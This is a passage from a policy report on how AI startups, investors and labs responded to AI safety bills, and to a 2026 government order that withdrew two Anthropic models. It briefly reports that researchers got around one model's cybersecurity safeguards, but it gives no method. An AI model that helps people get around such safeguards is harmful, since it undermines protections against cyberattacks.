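Midha said developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used for any of the dangers listed in the bill. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. A later amendment lowered the standard to reasonable care. In its August letter, the venture capital association still attacked a requirement to rule out any "hazardous capability", although the Assembly committee's amendments had already replaced that language.

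Midha also warned that progress in computing would soon bring small developers under the bill, but this seems unlikely given the bill's thresholds. It covered a new model only if training exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. If better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations, that model could fall outside too. Under the committee's amendments, a state agency could change the operations threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold.

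Midha's warning would have been much stronger before Wiener added the $100 million condition, because falling computing prices would have let smaller companies cross the 10²⁶ threshold. Midha knew about the amendment but thought startups would struggle to work out whether costs such as researchers' salaries or earlier training runs counted. The late version of the bill counts only the cost of computing, at average market prices, which removes most of that difficulty.

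Wiener said SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving out of the state. Startups could already be sued under ordinary liability law if their products caused harm, and the bill did not change that risk.

### Would they have lost models?

Many startups build on open-weight models, which cost little to run and can't be switched off remotely. Y Combinator described the bill's shutdown requirement as a possible "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Meta, whose Llama models had been downloaded more than 300 million times, argued that developers would release fewer models if they were held responsible for everything other people did with them. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports Meta's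 argument and the supporters' reply that the bill would spare the vast majority of startups. Both claims can be true, because a startup exempt from the bill could still lose access to new models if developers stopped releasing them.

Wiener amended the shutdown requirement to make clear that it ended once a model left the developer's possession. The rules on fine-tuning were a bigger problem for open models. A developer remained responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned below the threshold, and very little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The Assembly committee cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's estimated training data. Meta could therefore have faced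 questions about a dangerous copy that someone outside the company had made in a few hours.

So the startups had some reason to fear that fewer open models would be available in future, though the models they already used were not at risk because none had reached 10²⁶ operations.

API customers faced a different danger. If a lab had found an unreasonable risk in a covered model, it would have had to keep the model off the market, and in an emergency it might have shut down one that products already relied on. Labs might also have restricted fine-tuning through their APIs to limit their responsibility, a side effect that Williams and colleagues expect from duties on labs. But the bill would also have protected customers by voiding any contract term that made them take on the lab's liability under the bill in exchange for access. Neither the venture capital association nor the US Chamber mentioned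 that clause.

Y Combinator and the US Chamber both objected out of concern for open models, and the reported objections do not include losing access to an API. The best-known startup protest against an AI safety bill is therefore weak evidence that relying on APIs leads businesses to oppose such bills, and better evidence that startups value models that a lab cannot withdraw.

### The amendments and the veto

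Wiener had promised to keep startups out of the bill, and he says this promise led to the $100 million threshold. He published that change before Y Combinator released its letter, but the founders still signed it. Later versions dropped the perjury requirement and a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove the division, and he told an audience at Y Combinator that he was open to doing so. In his July letter he complained that neither Y Combinator nor a16z had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023. a16z (2024) answered in August that the bill would still hinder innovation and investment.

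The lobbying did not stop the legislature from passing SB 1047. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it 41 to 9 on August 28, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He warned against curtailing innovation but did not mention startups losing access to models.

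Newsom's reasoning for the veto could have been bad for the startups that wanted it, because a law based on how businesses use AI would put more duties on companies that sell hospital software or screen job applicants, and fewer on labs. Investors took a similar position. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", and Y Combinator thought responsibility should rest with the people who abuse AI tools. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a downstream business does worst when a rule binds only that business and best when it binds only the lab. The founders may have signed a letter whose principles were better for their investors than for them.

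It is hard to say how much the startups influenced the veto, because Meta, Google and several members of Congress also opposed the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concludes that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure", but doesn't distinguish pressure from small companies from that of the rest of the industry. The startups probably helped most by providing a sympathetic example, since the argument that the bill would hurt small firms would have carried less weight if only Google had made it. House Science Committee Democrats raised the same concern in a published letter, warning that SB 1047 could cement the dominance of large AI companies.

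### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener then based SB 53 on their advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Spent over $100 million training a model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Spent over $100 million training frontier models |
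| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Keep a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed | Signed with amendments |

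Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Wiener narrowed SB 53 repeatedly to answer its critics. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the amendments removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. All nine registered opponents on the committee's list are associations, such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. No startup registered against the bill, and neither did Y Combinator or a16z. Most of the more than 50 listed supporters are unions, charities and AI safety groups, but they also include Anthropic and a few startups.

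SB 1047 had already spared almost every startup, and 140 of them protested anyway, so the threshold probably doesn't explain why founders were quieter about SB 53 in 2025. The bills differed more in what they required of labs. SB 53 has no ban on releasing risky models, no shutdown requirement and no new liability for harm, so it gives a lab little reason to withdraw a model or stop publishing one. This would explain the quieter response if the founders in 2024 were mainly afraid of losing access to models.

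Investors may also not have asked startups to sign anything. Transformer reports that opponents took their complaints about SB 53 to Wiener's office more than to the newspapers, and outsiders cannot count private meetings. The 2026 disputes over model access are a better test of what startups do when they are about to lose it. These disputes include the letter against the June order on Claude and the Little Tech Association's campaign on Chinese open-weight models.

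TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly objected that SB 53's exemption for small firms ignored small developers of dangerous models. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had built a very capable model with relatively few resources. They also wanted the bill to say that a lab's duties end when another company substantially modifies its model. Covering small developers and limiting labs' duties in this way would both have moved responsibility away from large labs, and the second change could have left it with downstream businesses.

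AI labs were less hostile to SB 53 than their trade associations were. Anthropic supported the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. But the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which count some of these companies as members, campaigned against it. A large member can benefit from this because the association takes the blame for opposing a popular bill.

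### Overriding state laws

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. ITPro quotes him complaining about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Efforts in Washington to stop states from regulating AI continued in 2026.

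Downstream businesses have good reasons to want a single national rule, but very few of the state bills it would spare them are about safety. MultiState (2025) tracked 1,102 state bills on AI in 2025 and found only a dozen about AI safety. Another 320 concerned deepfakes, and 33 were broad consumer protection bills similar to Colorado's law, which puts duties on companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending.

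A startup that sells software for screening job applicants has no duties under SB 53, but a law like Colorado's could cost it a lot. If it supports pre-emption to escape Colorado's rules, it also helps remove California's rules for labs, perhaps without having any opinion about them. Its support for pre-emption is therefore poor evidence that it opposes safety restrictions, though it makes the startup a convenient ally for a lab that wants to be rid of SB 53.

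### Businesses that want rules for labs

Some companies that build on AI models publicly supported SB 53. Andreas Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, and Darius Emrani runs Scorecard, a platform for companies that build AI agents. Both praised the bill in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and both companies appear on the committee's list of supporters. Emrani argued that transparency had made self-driving cars safer and could do the same for agents. A politician's office collected these endorsements, a weakness they share with the letters against SB 1047. Elicit also grew out of a non-profit that worked on AI safety, so its founders may have supported the bill out of conviction.

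In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, DigitalEurope, a trade group whose members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, joined allies in warning that startups could be "regulated out of existence". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, instead supported duties on the providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. It feared that small firms would otherwise have to pay for compliance problems that started with their suppliers.

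The theory predicts this for firms that cannot inspect the models they use. This also shows why an association's membership matters, since DigitalEurope and DIGITAL SME both invoked small companies, but only DIGITAL SME consisted mainly of them.

Large users of AI took a different position as the EU AI Act's deadlines approached. In a July 2025 letter, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the European Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as medical devices and recruitment. The high-risk rules can bind manufacturers and employers directly, so many of the signatories had duties of their own to postpone, unlike the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter. The French lab Mistral also signed the European letter, which came from an initiative led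 by the venture capital firm General Catalyst.

The Commission refused a general pause, and the duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned. In November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The companies may have influenced this proposal, though the technical standards they needed for compliance were also late. The proposed delay mainly helped companies that build or use AI for particular purposes, and left the labs' duties in place.

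American associations have also begun to ask for safety rules. Two days after the November 2026 midterm elections, the Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Two years earlier, it had opposed SB 1047 because the bill regulated "the foundational tools that startups" build on (Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*). It had also opposed SB 53.

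The group may have concluded that customers will not buy AI products they consider unsafe. Or it may prefer one modest federal standard to stricter laws in several states. A good test would be whether it still wanted federal standards if Congress let California and New York keep their own laws.

### How many organisations lobby on AI

OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles US lobbying reports, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. Many of them use AI but do not make it. The advocacy group Public Citizen studied the reports for 2023 and found more than 3,400 lobbyists working on AI issues. Technology companies had hired about a fifth of them, and the rest worked for clients in industries such as finance, health care and education.

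Users of AI therefore have a large presence in Washington, but the reports do not show that they oppose safety restrictions, because an organisation must name the issues it lobbied on but not the side it took. A hospital group that wants clearer rules on AI diagnosis is counted alongside a lab fighting an audit requirement. If federal lobbying resembles the state bills that MultiState tracked, of which about 1% concerned safety, most of these organisations were lobbying on issues other than safety.

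Spending figures have a similar problem, because organisations report one total for all the issues they lobby on. The totals are most informative for companies that do little besides AI. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000. A bank's total could be far higher and include almost no lobbying on AI. The forms also have no field for whether an organisation trains models or rents them, so whoever sorts the names has to judge which are makers and which are users. Cursor does both and could go in either group.

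Startups that lobby through an investor or an association may not appear in these records. Most of Y Combinator's signatories would not have appeared even in the month they signed, and their campaign targeted California's state government, which has a separate disclosure system.

### Who funds the super PACs

Election spending is easier to attribute because super PACs must name their donors. These US political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI, had more than $100 million by June 2026. Its main donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a16z, and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). Meta started a separate super PAC for California in 2025.

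These donors are mostly labs, people who run labs, and investors. The most notable exception is Perplexity, an AI search company that Leading the Future named among its first backers. Perplexity offers other labs' models along with its own, so it is partly a downstream business.

Investors are harder to classify. Andreessen Horowitz has backed Cursor, which pays to use frontier models, and Mistral, which trains them and publishes some of their weights. A law that made open-weight releases riskier could hurt both investments, and the firm's donations do not show which one it wanted to protect.

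The money for safety rules also comes partly from a lab. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by technology workers, unions and parents, started in June 2026 with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the election. An employee of a downstream business could therefore help fund stricter regulation while the company's investors pay to prevent it.

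Leading the Future announced in 2025 that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The bill put no duties on ordinary startups, so the interests of the labs and investors who funded the campaign more easily explain the decision to oppose him. Downstream businesses would have struggled to match that funding. If each of the 140 startups behind Y Combinator's letter had given $10,000, they would have raised $1.4 million, less than 2% of what Leading the Future had.

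## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, with almost no notice. Fable returned on July 1. Customers lost models they were already using, whereas the founders who opposed SB 1047 had worried about models that nobody had built yet. Because the timing had nothing to do with the customers' own plans, the episode is a rough natural experiment in who protests when access is cut off.

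It was a short and fairly mild experiment, though. Fable had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9, putting Fable 5 on general sale and limiting Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

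The next day officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

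Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic by then. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended the company's access when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

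The bypass therefore seems to have triggered an order that some officials already wanted. Critics who showed that the bypass was harmless would have answered only part of the government's case.

### Why everyone lost access

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. Export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered a French engineer working in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

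APIs make such a ban particularly hard to apply. If a programmer uses Claude through Cursor, for example, Anthropic would have to rely on Cursor to check the programmer's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned affected companies that they might need controls on every internal tool or automated agent that could send a request to the restricted models.

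The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department had advised in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that such users might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order covered citizens of every other country as well, and it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

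All of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, as did rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Downstream businesses still had several fairly good substitutes after losing one lab's newest product.

### Companies that raised the alarm

Firms with money at stake in a lab do not always oppose restrictions on it. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Claude to its own cloud customers, yet Jassy took the problem to senior officials rather than raising it only with Anthropic. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on the evening of June 11 or the following morning, but did not name the companies.

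Amazon's motives are unclear. It can sell disappointed customers another lab's model, and it runs computer systems that attackers would like to break into. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. Nobody has shown that he wanted the government to ban Fable, or expected it to. Amazon refused to discuss the conversations. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked that the company had "snitched", while others were sorry they had never used Fable.

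Amazon then helped Anthropic and the government review the bypass. It also joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common scale for rating how serious such bypasses are. A researcher who classified companies by their investments in Anthropic, or their earnings from it, would have counted Amazon as a clear opponent of the order.

### The Free Fable letter

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the software company Corridor, organised the best-known protest, an open letter published on a website called Free Fable. In it, he and other security specialists asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to reverse the order. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* reported more than 30 signatories. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 as of the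 evening of Sunday, June 14. By early Tuesday the number had passed 125, according to Nusca's *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (2026), and it soon approached 150.

Most of the signatories named in press reports work in security. They include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the former National Security Agency official Vinh Nguyen, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, and security staff at large companies. Academics at Johns Hopkins also signed. Some signatories worked at Adobe, Zoom, Nvidia or Google, but an employee's signature does not show that the company opposed the order. About as many people signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047, but they were founders, who could more easily speak for their businesses.

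The signatories made two arguments that don't fit together perfectly. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", but also said that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could reproduce the ability that had alarmed officials. The second argument is the letter's strongest evidence against the order, but it also suggests that some users had a good substitute for that ability. Fable may well have been better at other security work.

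Their demands were moderate. They wanted officials to evaluate models scientifically, with advice from industry and universities, and to make rules through a democratic process. They also wanted transparent enforcement, with "appropriate time given to remediate", and restrictions that went no further than public safety required. A signatory could consistently support a law that let the government block a dangerous model. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it wanted the government to have such a power, provided the process was fair and based on technical facts.

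Some security companies were also open to future restrictions. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, didn't think access to Mythos necessarily needed restricting yet, but he expected that models might one day be able to do serious harm to American companies (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

The letter only loosely fits the prediction from economic theory that a lab and its customers will campaign together against a government order. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She then signed the letter. Anthropic therefore gave at least one prominent critic the evidence she needed, but there is no sign that it organised or paid for the campaign. When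 Axios asked about the letter, Anthropic referred it to the company's earlier statement.

### Waiting, switching and suing

Most customers probably lost little money, because they had barely begun to use the improvement they lost. Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 million a year with Opus 4.8 and would make $6 million with Fable. Nineteen days without Fable would cost it about $52,000. Its switching costs would be low because it had built its software around older models. If the order had also removed every good substitute and cut the company's profit to an annual rate of $2.5 million, the same nineteen days would have cost about $182,000.

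However, nobody knew on June 12 that the shutdown would last nineteen days. A company that expected to lose Fable for good had much more reason to protest than the eventual losses suggest. Security partners may have lost more than other customers, because many had been using the Mythos preview since April to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that the order narrowed the time companies had to prepare for AI-powered attacks.

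Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23 to overturn the order. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

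That claim is surprising for a model that had been on sale for three days, particularly while Opus 4.8 was still available. Legion also warned that it could never regain competitive ground lost during the suspension, but its competitors had lost Fable too. A company seeking an urgent court order has to show irreparable harm, so it has good reason to describe its loss in the strongest terms. Still, the lawsuit shows that at least one small firm cared enough to pay for lawyers, which costs far more than signing a letter.

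Other customers could switch models. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that called Fable or Mythos, send its requests elsewhere and review their arrangements with suppliers. Forrester's *Total Recall* told technology buyers to consider who could switch off a model and with how little warning. Following this advice would make businesses less dependent on any one lab, but it comes from firms that sell advice, and it doesn't show how many customers changed a contract.

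American firms began shifting to Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many labs' models, long before the order. Fortune (2026) reported on June 16 that Chinese companies had already supplied the platform's four most-used models the previous week, and Fable did not go offline until the Friday evening of that week. By mid-July, Chinese models carried a record 58% of the tokens that American firms processed there, according to Fortune (2026). Price explains the shift better than the order does. Digital Today connects the gap to American companies' move away from flat-rate subscriptions, and Gizmodo reports that businesses kept choosing cheaper models even after Fable came back.

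Firms that use OpenRouter are also unusually ready to switch, since they chose a service designed for switching between models. A hospital that buys Claude through a cloud company might have just waited.

To separate the order's effect from the effect of prices, a researcher would need a comparison group of similar firms that kept access. The government's order could have created one if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because companies with only American staff would have kept Fable while companies with foreign staff lost it. Instead, Anthropic shut out everyone, which left no comparison group. A downstream business did sue over a model it had just started using, and a major investor did report a flaw in its own investment, so the episode shows that both responses happen. It doesn't show how common either response is, or how much less switching there would have been without the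 order.

### Approved partners and a limited GPT-5.6

On June 26 a letter from Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies and their foreign employees, but it did nothing for Fable's customers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter named the recipients. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, said it was unclear which companies were chosen. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

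On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reports.

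| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On general sale | Vetted partners | Unreleased |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Unreleased |
| June 26 | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations | About 20 companies |
| July 1 | On general sale again | Approved US organisations | Limited preview |
| July 9 | On general sale | Talks on adding more partners | On general sale |

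The approved lists, like a lab's trusted-access scheme, gave businesses a reason to seek admission for themselves instead of campaigning for access for everyone. But while a business turned away by one lab can try another, a business turned away by the Commerce Department has no other agency to apply to.

Officials were still working out how to carry out an executive order that President Trump had signed on June 2. It told agencies to set up a framework for labs to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release (Fortune, 2026). Trump had postponed signing it in May after his adviser David Sacks warned that voluntary testing could become licensing in practice, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026). The signed order ruled out mandatory licences, but ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence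 requirement on Anthropic.

A source told Axios that OpenAI got permission for a wide release in early July, after more government testing. A White House official denied this, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided when to release their models. According to Gioino (2026), the administration had finished the voluntary framework by August 4, when it met AI companies to discuss it.

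### Complaints about unpredictable rules

Executives at frontier labs told Politico that the administration's improvised restrictions were more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Their industry had given heavily to Trump's campaign, hoping he would leave AI alone. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, similarly thought Biden's proposed rules were "flawed and overly complex" but at least predictable (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

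If a downstream business knows that officials test every new model for up to 30 days, it can plan its own product launch around the delay, but it cannot plan for a phone call that removes a model in 90 minutes. It might therefore accept a stricter rule in exchange for fair warning. Few downstream businesses have said so, however, and the complaints in the press come mostly from labs and policy experts.

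OpenAI did speak on their behalf, objecting that limiting GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", according to Cybersecurity Dive. As the theory predicts, a lab that wants fewer restrictions gains sympathy by pointing to its customers, whether or not they asked it to. In August, Senate Democrats likewise argued that the administration's lack of clarity had pushed American companies towards cheaper Chinese models. The OpenRouter figures only weakly support that claim, because the models were already popular for their low prices.

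The order could also make labs withhold useful abilities and warnings about danger. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that security experts feared labs would try to avoid a similar punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the security researcher Peter Girnus argues that Anthropic invited the order by describing its product as a munition. If other labs reach the same conclusion, they may publish fewer warnings, which would be bad for safety.

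### Why the government reversed the order

The Free Fable letter probably did not cause the reversal. It had nearly 150 signatories by about June 16, the day talks between Anthropic and officials ended without a deal. Public criticism of the order may even have hardened attitudes at first. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a blog post dismissing Amazon's report and then enlisted an outside expert whom officials considered a "radical Democrat", which "added fuel to the fire".

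The evidence for negotiation is stronger. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and Lutnick credited "significant progress" in daily talks when he approved the first partners. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and promptly report serious bypasses. It also had a strong commercial reason to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the government could have obstructed the company's share sale.

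The deal included a new filter to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter works in over 99% of cases but causes more false refusals during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they thought the old ones were that good, the filter may have mattered mainly because it let officials end the dispute without admitting a mistake.

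The fix is further evidence that the letter had little influence. Its signatories had mocked Fable's original safeguards as too aggressive, but Fable returned with stricter ones, which blocked more of security teams' work than the originals had.

Foreign governments also objected. European officials were frustrated that decisions in Washington could cut them off, and leaders at the G7 summit that week discussed relying less on American companies. These objections may have added to the pressure for a quick settlement, but the administration restored Mythos to American organisations first and was still discussing access for foreign partners when Fable returned. Legion's lawsuit may also have had an influence, since the government approved the first partners three days after Legion sued. Officials may have preferred to settle before a judge could examine their legal argument, though nobody involved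 has said so.

The participants' accounts may not be fully reliable. Anthropic and the Commerce Department both had reason to credit constructive talks, and neither would have wanted to announce that a petition or lawsuit had changed the government's mind. The letter could also have helped indirectly by making it harder for officials to keep insisting that the bypass was uniquely dangerous.

The case of GPT-5.6 is roughly comparable. Its limits ended after thirteen days without a public campaign like Free Fable, while Fable's customers waited nineteen days. The cases differ because OpenAI had agreed to a temporary preview from the start and had no angry customers who had already lost the model. But in both cases, the government relented soon after the lab cooperated with further testing, which suggests that a lab's cooperation mattered more than its customers' protests.

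## Startup opposition to a ban on Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models protect a business from a shutdown like the one in June, and Chinese labs make most of the best ones. In July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration might stop American companies from using Chinese models, nearly 200 startups wrote to the president and his officials to object. They were defending their main alternative to frontier AI APIs and argued that a ban would make Anthropic and OpenAI stronger.

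### What the government was considering

The dispute followed the July 16 release of Kimi K3, which anyone could download for free. Fortune (2026) ranked it among the most capable models in the world. Its maker, Moonshot, also made the model that Cursor's Composer 2.5 is built on.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were returning to ideas the administration had dropped the year before. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked those ideas, but some of them had since left. On July 29 Senator Tom Cotton proposed a narrower measure, a ban for federal contractors, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton (2026)). These measures would have had very different effects on a startup that runs Kimi on American servers:

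| Measure | Likely effect on the startup |
|---|---|
| Trade blacklist for Chinese labs | May need a licence to use their models |
| Security advisory | No legal change, but its customers may object |
| Liability for hosting companies | Its host must guarantee security and pay for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules | Anything from paperwork to a ban |
| Ban for federal contractors | Must drop Kimi or give up government work |

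A blacklist might have achieved less than its supporters hoped. A source told Axios that adding Chinese labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List would effectively cut off access for Americans without a licence. But a joint report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that Zhipu, another Chinese lab, is already on that list, and its weights are still publicly available.

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect America's technological lead. On July 22 the White House science chief, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of theft, saying it had secretly distilled Claude Fable by training its own model on Fable's outputs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied that distillation alone could not have produced Kimi K3 in the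 two weeks after Fable's return, according to *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (华侨网, 2026). His argument doesn't rule out distillation from older Claude models.

Only the fear of cyberattacks would make a ban a safety restriction, since the theft charge concerns how Moonshot made the model rather than harm the model could do.

### The startups' letters

The startups wrote on July 22 through the newly formed Little Tech Association. They addressed President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories included the privacy company Proton and Y Combinator, which had organised the startup letter against SB 1047. Y Combinator is also a partner of the American Innovators Network, a separate group that claims to represent "Little Tech".

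The association argued that American leadership requires good American open models and continued access to the open models available worldwide. A ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading elsewhere, so startups' foreign competitors would still have access to them. According to IT之家's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026), the letter named Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 as models that American companies should be able to use, and called losing them a "tax on intelligence".

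The association wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. Its executive director, Harry Godfrey, asked policymakers to use a "scalpel rather than sledgehammer". That slogan could describe policies as different as security tests for models that handle medical records and Cotton's contractor ban, which would hurt any startup that sells to the government.

Suhail Doshi, an association member and the founder of the AI infrastructure startup Particle, predicted that a ban would immediately destroy hundreds of companies. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reports his argument that Anthropic would benefit because startups would have to pay more for models.

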